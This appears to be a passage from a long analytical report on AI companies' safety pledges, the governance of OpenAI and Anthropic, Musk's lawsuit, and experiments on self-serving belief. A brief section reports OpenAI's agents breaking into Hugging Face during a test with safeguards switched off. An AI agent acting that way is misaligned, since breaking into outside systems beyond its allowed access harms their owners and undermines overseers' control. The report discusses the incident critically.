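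On 30 November OpenAI proposed a starting point for industry-wide safety standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, Brockman and the company write that keeping people in control is both "the reason to keep building AI" and a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Accepting any such limit is a significant change for a company founded to build AGI. For the limit to work as a test, OpenAI and its rivals would need to agree on how to measure the gap between people and machines, and let someone else measure it.

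### Two readings of a dropped promise

A company that abandons a promise may have learned something, or it may be protecting itself from a test it expects to fail. These look alike from outside because in both cases the company says conditions have changed. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge is the best case to examine, since the company has published the old and new policies and a long explanation.

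Some of that explanation does seem to reflect learning. In 2023 few people knew how hard it would be to tell whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The politics also changed. In the weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit, it was reasonable to hope that binding rules would follow.

The argument about safeguards that one company can't provide is less convincing. By Anthropic's account, it recognised when it wrote the original policy that some of them would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It pledged to pause if it couldn't achieve them, so finding that they are out of reach is no reason to drop the pledge. Competition wasn't new information either, since Anthropic's case for existing had always assumed it.

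Anthropic's real reason for dropping the pledge must be that it now thinks pausing alone would do more harm than good. It may be right, but this is the argument from participation again, and the pledge was one of the few possible tests of whether the company would ever put safety ahead of that argument.

The timing is also suspicious, though less than it might seem. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its latest model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It removed the pledge two weeks later. A company that wanted to escape its promise would act at about that time, but an honest one might too, since people often discover what is wrong with a threshold only when they get close to it. If we assume that the two explanations are equally likely before considering the timing, and that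 a company escaping its promise has an 80% chance of acting this late and an honest one 50%, then the timing raises the probability of escape from 50% to only 62%.

We might learn more from the direction of the changes. If a company changes its rules only because it is learning, it should sometimes find that they were too lax and tighten them to its own disadvantage. Anthropic's record is mixed. It has added thresholds for AI research and for more serious weapons programmes, and has given outsiders a larger role. But when a rule was close to taking effect, Anthropic has usually loosened it or made it less specific. It turned the self-copying threshold into a "checkpoint" that called for more tests, lengthened the interval between full tests from three months to six, and dropped the commitment to define level 4 in advance.

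Private documents would be better evidence than any of this. Anthropic's board papers would make the charitable reading much more likely if they showed directors comparing the risks of pausing and continuing, with figures for both, and much less likely if they were mostly about the revenue that a pause would cost. A record of how OpenAI divided its computing power would settle most of the argument over its 20% pledge.

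Future conduct could also separate the two readings. A company that dropped a promise because its rivals wouldn't make the same one should be eager to restore it once they do. Anthropic has partly committed to this, because its 2026 policy requires it to match its competitors if all of them adopt strong safeguards. It could go further by saying which agreement, with which companies and inspectors, would be enough to restore the original pledge. OpenAI could say whether it still intends to stop competing with a safer project that gets close to AGI, and whether it thinks any of its present rivals would qualify.

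## Whether the law can hold a company to its mission

A company can drop a voluntary pledge because outsiders usually cannot enforce it. A legal duty should be harder to escape. OpenAI and Anthropic both have missions with some legal force, and in 2026 a California jury heard Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

### Charities and public benefit corporations

A charity has a stated purpose and no shareholders. It may pay salaries and own businesses, but its directors must use its assets for that purpose and can't hand them to insiders. If the directors break these rules, the people the charity was meant to help usually can't sue, and neither can most donors. Enforcement is mainly up to the state attorney general, who can ask a court to recover the assets or remove the directors. OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general because it is incorporated in Delaware and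 based in California.

A public benefit corporation has shareholders and no legal limit on its profits. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute assigns no weights to these three. Directors meet this duty if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and don't decide something that no person of sound judgement would approve. They must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but they choose the standards for measuring it.

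Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough. OpenAI isn't listed, so at the $852 billion valuation given in the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI*, the people suing would need about $17 billion worth. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that price, the people suing would need about 20,600 shares. Going public therefore makes the duty far easier to enforce, though mostly for people who bought their shares to make money. People who own no shares can't sue under this rule, even though the mission is meant to benefit all of humanity.

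The public benefit corporation form does more to protect directors who want to put the mission first than to force them to. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price and then either refused or accepted the offer.

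### OpenAI's nonprofit and the dismissal of Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, so it couldn't sell shares and depended on donors such as Musk, who gave $38 million. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before profit and that they would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

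The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. Former directors later testified at Musk's trial that Altman had misled them.

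The board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, and no court ruled that it had exceeded its powers. But most of the company's value lay in its staff, who were free to leave, and legal drafting can't make employees accept the use of such a power.

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, whose work Fortune (2026) covered, draws a harsher lesson. He and his co-author Idan Reiter write of "Ben & Jerry's risk", the risk that people appointed to guard a mission hurt both the mission and the investors. The name refers to the ice-cream maker whose independent board fought with its owner, Unilever, over the brand's social mission. Fried points out that Altman is still at OpenAI, while the directors who cared about safety and several leading safety researchers are gone. He describes the outcome fairly, but the researchers might have left anyway, as Anthropic's founders did nearly three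 years before the board dismissed Altman.

### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities must describe their mission in an annual tax return. Simon Willison collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (2026). He notes that these descriptions have legal weight because the IRS can use them to judge whether a charity should keep its tax exemption.

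| Tax years | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way would probably do the most good for humanity "as a whole", without having to make money for investors. Help the world build safe AI, spread its benefits as widely and evenly as possible, and share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | Drops building AI as part of a larger community and sharing plans openly |
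| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Now to build general-purpose AI "that benefits humanity". OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself instead of helping the world to build it |
| 2022–2023 | Adds the word "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Keeps one sentence, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

The removal of "safely" drew most of the attention. Gioino writes that every earlier filing included the word, but in her quotations it appears only in the 2022 and 2023 wording, though the older versions mention "safe" AI. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits at Tufts University, said that without an explicit reference to safety in the mission, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

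He may be right about accountability, but the edit to OpenAI's tax form is weaker evidence of a change in the company's intentions than it looks. OpenAI's Charter had stated the mission in almost the same words, also without "safely", since 2018, six years before the edit.

Two other deletions in 2024 deserve more attention than they got. OpenAI no longer described itself as free from the need to make a financial return, and it no longer promised to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. That promise was the closest any of these versions came to a measurable commitment. The timing of the financial deletion matters because in late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured.

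### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It gave up on ending the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They had leverage because the nonprofit's control of the subsidiary, and its claim on profits above the cap, were charitable assets that the directors couldn't simply give away.

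The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got 26% of the new corporation, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft got 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest, with no cap on their returns. The Foundation still appoints every member of the corporation's board. Gioino describes the deal as the nonprofit giving up 74% of its control, which confuses owning shares with choosing directors.

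Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal, on conditions. The main ones were that:

- the corporation's mission must be the same as the nonprofit's;
- its directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security;
- a safety committee of the nonprofit can require precautions, up to stopping the release of a model;
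- the committee's chair can't sit on the corporation's board;
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed.

The condition on safety decisions is stricter than public benefit law. Under that law, a director who released a risky model because a rival was gaining customers could defend the decision as a balancing of interests. The condition removes that defense, but the director could still argue that keeping up with the rival served the mission, since OpenAI holds that it must be at the cutting edge to influence the outcome. The condition forbids acting on a particular motive, and directors who do so rarely put it in writing.

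Fried doubts that the restructuring fixed what went wrong in 2023. He told Fortune that the guardians are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", and he worries that they could again damage the company and its mission. Someone more worried about safety than about investors would fear the opposite, that the Foundation will never dare to use its veto. Employees now hold shares with unlimited upside, so they have more to lose from a halted release than they did when the old board dismissed Altman.

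### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, after dropping an earlier case in state court. He argued that OpenAI had created a trust by accepting his donations for a charitable purpose, and that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken it by building a business to enrich themselves. His main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he accused Microsoft of helping. Donors ordinarily cannot enforce a charity's purpose themselves, so he needed the argument about a trust.

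Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to award more than $100 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm rather than to him. He also wanted to undo the company's move away from its original form.

OpenAI replied that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit. Its lawyers argued that it had to find investors because advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of computing, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). OpenAI also accused Musk of suing to help his own AI company. In early 2018, Musk had proposed taking control of OpenAI through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by folding it into Tesla, as International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) recounts. The proposal made it harder for him to present himself as a defender of the nonprofit form, though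 he could still be right that others later misused the charity.

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

The cut-off date was August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. The jury concluded that any harm to Musk came before those dates and that he knew, or should have known, about the shift towards profit years before he sued.

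The court did not decide whether OpenAI had departed from its mission. Musk wrote afterwards that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that the only question was when they did it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the lawsuit an after-the-fact contrivance. The verdict supports neither account, because a claim can be filed too late whether or not it is true.

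Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The appeal would have to deal with timing first. If Musk won on that issue, he would most likely get another hearing rather than a ruling that OpenAI broke its promises.

Deadlines for suing work better for a missed payment than for a gradual departure from a mission. OpenAI changed in steps. It created a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, later took larger investments from Microsoft, and moved to shares with uncapped returns in 2025. A donor may be unable to show much harm at the first step, and by the time the pattern is obvious, it may be too late to challenge how it began. California eases this problem by giving its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, but that office has already accepted the restructuring.

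### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a parent charity. The trust has five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and they have no financial stake in the company. It holds a single special share that lets it choose directors, but it can't sell the share or earn money from it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described the arrangement as giving the trustees the power, over time, to elect a majority of the board. They had advised Anthropic as its outside lawyers, so they knew the design well, but their account is a poor guide to its weaknesses.

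Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, repeats the claim but states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Ortutay's breakdown of the seven seats explains why the claim is qualified.

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Shareholders, with the seven founders casting 50.1% of the votes |
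| One | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent |

The trust therefore can't assemble a majority against the founders' wishes. It still checks their power, because the seventh director has to be someone the trust has put forward, so the founders can't fill a majority of the seats alone.

The committee in the last row can block one of the trust's choices, and the trust's power over directors helped a founder get a seat on it. Because the trust has so much power over the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock-exchange rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used that exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

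Critics also doubt how much the trustees could do between board elections. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly and can only replace directors who might. Gadinis notes that the trust doesn't make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board if it disagrees with them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. In some of these votes, employees outside the founding group use a special class of share, allotted almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

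Outside investors have much less influence than any of these groups. The founders own about 10% of the company but will keep 50.1% of the general votes until about three years after fewer than three of them remain. The structure protects Anthropic well against shareholders who want it to neglect safety, but less well if the founders change their minds. Michael Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), writes that it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety. OpenAI's board had more formal power in 2023 than Anthropic's trust has now, and it still had to reinstate Sam Altman days after firing him.

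### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public can face lawsuits if its prospectus is false or misleading, so it has more reason to describe its mission accurately in an S-1 than on a website. Hiltzik counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the 318-page S-1 and found the warning "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks to society, and that it couldn't guarantee its efforts to reduce them would succeed.

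Lawyers write warnings like these for almost every share offering, so they aren't a confession, but they do have a legal effect. Anthropic warned that pursuing its public benefit might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense, so an investor who bought shares anyway would find it hard to complain later. The warning that the purpose might not be achieved similarly protects the company if humanity doesn't benefit.

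Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that its business depends on using AI to build better AI and that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. It will accept outside evaluators on its own, but it will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic is making the argument from participation again, this time to investors.

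OpenAI had no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's when Anthropic's shares began trading. The Paypers reports that OpenAI may seek a listing as early as 2027. If it does, its lawyers will have to explain to investors how directors can ignore shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety.

### What a court can test

Suppose Anthropic's directors delay a model for six months over a safety worry, the delay costs $20 billion, and a shareholder with $2 million in stock sues. The judge would ask whether the directors had read the test results, whether any of them stood to gain personally, and whether a sensible person could have made the same choice. The directors would probably win. They would probably also have won if they had released the model on the same evidence after an equally careful meeting. Popper complained that Adler's theory fitted opposite acts equally well, and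 the duty to balance interests is much the same, since either decision can satisfy it. Judges can rule against directors who never considered the public benefit, but they will seldom overrule directors who considered it and gave other interests priority.

Courts are better at following assets. If a charity gives up control of a business, experts can estimate what that control was worth, and a judge can compare that estimate with what the charity received. Emails and bank records can show whether an executive took something that belonged to the charity. This was in principle the strongest part of Musk's case, since a claim that somebody stole a charity is at least partly about property. Courts can also decide when a person learned of a change, as the Oakland jury did, and whether a company lied to investors.

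Whether humanity benefited is much harder for a judge to decide. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people inside Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. A judge would have to choose a measure and a period, weigh some people's gains against others' losses, and compare the result with a world in which the company had never existed. Courts do make smaller comparisons of this kind. When a factory burns down, a judge can estimate the owner's lost profits from earlier years and similar factories. But there is no similar world without the company to use for comparison, and a company's certificate of incorporation contains no formula for the judge to apply.

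A company that wanted its mission to be enforceable in court could put narrower duties in that certificate. OpenAI once pledged a fifth of its computing power to safety research, and that pledge would have been fairly easy to enforce if it had been a legal duty with a definition of what counted. Directors could have met the duty and still made the world more dangerous, but someone with the right to sue could at least have checked the company's records to see whether they had met it.

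## The charge that the justification is self-serving

A judge can find out whether a company's directors read a safety report before they released a model, but judges seldom consider why the directors found the report reassuring. Many critics of AI companies think the reason is money. Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of the company, which raised roughly $81 billion when it listed its shares, and they would not have that stake if they had decided in 2021 that nobody should build frontier AI.

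### Lying, motivated reasoning and beliefs that happen to pay

Calling a belief self-serving can mean several things. Suppose a wine merchant tells his customers that a glass of red wine a day is good for the heart. He may know that it isn't, in which case he is lying. Or he may believe it because he enjoyed reading the encouraging studies and looked hard for mistakes in the others. This is motivated reasoning, which is sincere but bent towards the conclusion that suits him. Or he may have believed it since medical school and opened the shop partly for that reason, in which case he profits from a belief he formed for other reasons.

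A wine merchant's customers hear the same advice whether he is lying, engaged in motivated reasoning or neither, and his motives don't change the effect of wine on the heart. To show that he is lying, we would need something like a letter in which he admits it. Uneven treatment of the evidence would suggest motivated reasoning, especially if his opinion changed when he went into the trade. Proof that he held the same opinion beforehand would count in his favour.

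The emails from Musk's lawsuit are the best private evidence about what OpenAI's founders believed. They show that Altman and Musk worried about AI in private before they had anything to sell, which counts against the charge that the founders invented their fears. The emails are much weaker evidence of what either man believed after the money arrived.

Some of the harshest critics accept that people in the industry believe their own warnings. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) grants that the insiders who warn of extinction mean it, but adds that "just because *they* believe *it* doesn't mean *we* should believe *them*". In Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, a professor who builds AI tools for mathematicians grants that many employees sincerely think AI may destroy humanity and that only they can prevent it, but she thinks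 the story mainly serves their employers' profits.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument attacks a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Applied to AI developers, it goes roughly like this:

1. People who run or work for AI companies gain money, status and interesting work from the belief that building frontier AI is right.
2. People tend to believe what pays them, whether or not it is true.
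3. So these people would probably hold the belief even if it were false.
4. So the fact that they hold it is weak evidence that it is true.

The charge of self-interest gives us a reason to ignore developers' confidence, but no reason to think that they are wrong. If a surgeon who is paid by the operation tells us we need one, we should get a second opinion, but we shouldn't conclude that we are healthy. We would expect developers to be confident whether or not they were right, so, as in the earlier calculation about safety warnings, their confidence should barely change our opinion.

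The charge of self-interest matters less when outsiders can check a developer's reasons. Anthropic's claim that some safety methods work only on large models is a technical one that a researcher with no shares in the company can assess. The charge matters more when outsiders have to rely on the company's own judgement about, for example, how careful it is compared with its rivals, or what it would do if safety became very expensive. Much of the argument from participation depends on judgements like these.

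The step from the second premise to the third can fail. Some people joined AI companies because they already thought the work was right, so their salary can't explain why they think so. But if people choose their employer this way, agreement inside the company is little evidence that the work is right, even if everyone there is sincere.

Critics have interests too. Campaigners raise money from people they have alarmed, and a commentator may build an audience by mocking that alarm. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, says he isn't worried about extinction, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If we discount beliefs that benefit the people who hold them, we have to discount all of these too, which leaves us to compare the arguments.

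### Experiments on convenient ignorance

Economists have tested the second premise with small sums of money. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), participants chose between option A, which paid them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When participants could see all the amounts, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B.

Other participants saw only their own payments. A coin toss had determined whether the stranger's payments were the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. When A was bad for the stranger, only 37% chose B. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, even to themselves.

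But clicking a button takes a little effort, and people often judge a harmful omission less severely than a harmful act. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore gave participants two folders that were equally easy to open, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that didn't. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The table compares their results with the original ones. The original figure for people who didn't look comes from *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*, which reports that 56% did look.

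| | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the selfish option with all payments visible | 26% | 22% |
| Chose the selfish option when they could avoid looking | 63% | 78% |
| Didn't look | 44% | 53% |

Larson and Capra's experiment had only 54 students, half of whom made the decisions, but many others have since run versions of it. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the first meta-analysis of wilful ignorance, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that this reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

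The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, people deciding about climate damage made more selfish choices when the damage was hidden at first, though the difference depended on how they decided. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* tested for the same effect among bribe-takers and didn't find it. Perhaps people don't need an excuse for taking a bribe in a game if they don't think it's very wrong.

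The evidence that people avoid the information for selfish reasons is also weaker than it seems. In the original experiment, a participant who doesn't look knows that either option gives the stranger $3 on average (halfway between $1 and $5), and so has no reason to turn down the extra dollar. Even someone whose reason for not looking was innocent would therefore take it.

Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tested whether selfishness explains willful ignorance by having participants divide money either between themselves and a charity or between two charities. People declined to look at hidden information 22.5% of the time when their own money was at stake and 20.4% of the time when it wasn't, a difference that was not significant. Even when the decision involved no conflict, 13.5% didn't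 look. Apparently, some people want to avoid a hard choice and others aren't paying attention. About 17% of participants fitted the cynical description, acting generously when they could see everything but selfishly when they could avoid looking. About 61% were generous in both cases.

An AI company would be guilty of a similar wilful ignorance if it could easily find out whether it was making its rivals hurry and chose not to. Anthropic has published a great deal about how its own models might misbehave, so it is hardly avoiding that question, but it has apparently published much less about how far it has sped up other developers.

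### Experiments on risk and fairness

People can also look at the evidence and weigh it in their own favour. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), Christine Exley studied how people use risk as an excuse. She first found out how large a donation to the American Red Cross each participant valued as much as $10 for themselves. The participants then made choices involving lotteries, some of which paid them and some the charity.

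When both options paid the same recipient, people disliked risk to the charity's money about as much as risk to their own. This changed when they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity. If the donation was risky and their own money was certain, they heavily discounted the donation for its risk. If their own money was risky and the donation was certain, the risk bothered them much less. Both adjustments made it easier to keep the money.

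A developer could treat the uncertainty about AI selectively by dismissing extinction as speculative while counting a cure for cancer, which is also speculative, at nearly full value. Anthropic is less open to this charge than Andreessen because it publicly takes both possibilities seriously. But it could still be selective in how it judges the uncertain effect of its own participation.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, reviews perhaps the most relevant research. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of evidence from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Each also privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. On average, the motorcyclists guessed about $14,500 more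 than the drivers did, and the settlement they considered fair was about $17,700 higher.

In a later version, some pairs learned their roles before they read the evidence and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who learned their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. The bias seems to come in while people are reading, because they notice and remember what helps their side. Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failures to settle from 35% to 4%.

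None of these experiments tested AI developers. Most involved a few dollars and a decision that took minutes, whereas founding an AI company may involve billions of dollars and years of argument with well-informed opponents. The bias might be larger in AI companies, because the evidence is so ambiguous and colleagues share the same beliefs. Biased beliefs are easier to maintain when colleagues share them, according to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*. The bias might also be smaller, because outsiders constantly tell the developers that they are wrong. The experiments support the premise that people tend to believe what benefits them financially. But an average effect of 15.6 points doesn't show what any one participant did, and the experiments can't show whether Amodei or Altman has this bias.

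The lawsuit experiment suggests it is useful to ask whether someone formed a belief before or after taking the role that made it convenient.

### Safety warnings as advertising, distraction and lobbying

Cynics apply the charge to the companies' warnings as well as to their reasons for building. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, described OpenAI's account as "primarily a public-relations story" in the Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He traced the public-relations campaign back to 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because people might misuse it. On his reading, OpenAI's warnings that its technology is dangerous also imply that it is powerful and deserves large investments and a privileged legal status.

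Another Hindustan Times article applies the idea to Google and Microsoft too. It argues that when the companies warn the world about what they are building, they are also telling investors and engineers that they have something extraordinary, and presenting themselves as the only ones responsible enough to be trusted with it.

Other critics see the warnings as a distraction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes this view to Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. They argue that talk of a superintelligent takeover diverts attention from the economic and computing power a few companies are already accumulating. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, fears that rules written for "a future fantasy" would leave today's technology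 ungoverned.

The same framing can shift blame. In *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel told Straight Arrow that OpenAI was suggesting the model "went rogue" rather than admitting to a botched experiment. The Truthout article points out that OpenAI had switched off the agents' safeguards for the test and hadn't used routine monitoring that could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI disclosed both facts in its own report but gave more prominence to the agents' capabilities.

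The third suspicion is that companies want regulation that only they can afford. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) explains how this could happen. Depending on how legislators design them, licences, limits based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures may keep out small companies and people who give their models away. Legislators are more likely to pass such rules if they are frightened.

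Some of these claims are about motive and others are about effect. Stilgoe could be right that warnings about extinction draw attention away from other problems, even if every warning is sincere. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made people more worried about catastrophe, but it didn't make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators have limited time and may behave differently from people answering a survey, so Stilgoe's fear about regulation could still be justified.

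### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026 the writer Scott Alexander answered the cynics on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thinks their stories about advertising, distraction and regulation are all clearly false, and he gives three reasons.

He first argues that experts who don't work for the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award with Hinton and LeCun, began giving similar warnings that year. Neither works for a major AI company.

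Unaffiliated researchers face pressure, but it probably doesn't make them exaggerate the danger. According to *Akash's Shortform*, a forum discussion, many people in AI safety hope to work for a leading company one day and expect to lose the chance if they criticise it strongly. The companies and one sympathetic funder also provide much of the field's money. Researchers in that position can safely say that AI might kill everyone, since the companies say so too, but saying that Anthropic should close is riskier. Their agreement about the danger is therefore better evidence than their silence about whether a particular company should exist.

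Alexander's second reason is that the companies' leaders were worried about AI before they had AI companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence and human survival in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Alexander writes that Musk had no AI business then, but Musk had already invested in DeepMind, though he said he did so to keep an eye on the technology and not for the return.

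This is the strongest part of the reply, because someone can't have invented a fear in 2013 to promote a product they would start selling ten years later. In terms of the lawsuit experiment, Amodei and Altman read the evidence about danger before they knew which side they would be on.

A person can still be sincerely frightened of AI and notice that fear sells. In June 2015 Altman said that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build "great companies" before it did. In the blog post from that February, he also hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". This closely matches the cynical theory about regulation, but Altman wrote it before he had a company that could benefit from such rules.

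### Whether the plots would make sense

Alexander's third reason is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". This seems right about the crudest versions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* cites an autumn 2026 poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. In another, 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. Few companies would want their publicity to have that effect. But investors are a different audience from voters, and Anthropic sold its shares successfully two months later, after warning buyers of existential risk.

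The companies' lobbying is a better test of the charge. Opponents of SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, called it an attempt by big AI companies to shut out competitors. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after amendments. Scott Alexander is right that this discredits the accusation about that bill. It is weaker evidence against the general suspicion, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and so would have been little use to a company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals.

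An open letter from July 2026 is more informative. In it, technology companies urged the American government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A ban would have removed some of the leading companies' cheapest competition. Yet OpenAI and Google both signed, though only after the letter first appeared, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Anthropic didn't sign. Its absence fits a wish to keep competitors out, but it also fits a sincere worry, since people can sometimes strip the safeguards from models they have downloaded.

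### Worry about AI as a reason to build it

Alexander's evidence concerns the belief that AI is dangerous. The mission-driven justification also depends on the belief that a particular company should build it, and most people who think AI is dangerous don't run AI companies. A person can be sincere about the danger and also want to be rich, to be famous, to solve the hardest problem in science or to be the one in control when it matters.

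The order of events is also less favourable here. Amodei was worried in 2013, but nobody could believe that Anthropic makes the world safer until Anthropic existed. He and his colleagues have had to judge their own carefulness, their rivals' carelessness and their effect on the race from inside the company, like the participants who learned their roles first. The participants who did better had listed the weaknesses in their own case, as Carlsmith did at length before he joined Anthropic. But he was deciding whether to take a job there, which is a little easier than deciding whether one's own company should exist.

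OpenAI's early years show how different motives can exist in the same company. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. He recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. Alexander quotes the story from *The New Yorker* to show that Amodei's concern was real. The story supports that, but it is one participant's memory, and someone who believed that OpenAI had to win for humanity's sake might have asked the same question as someone who only wanted to win.

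Alexander does defend building in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, where he guesses that removing any one company would slow AI down by less than 10%, because its staff and computing power would move to competitors. He would prefer a worried company to stay and lobby for a slowdown that binds everyone. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs an extremely good reason not to stop. They disagree even though both think the danger is real and the warnings are sincere.

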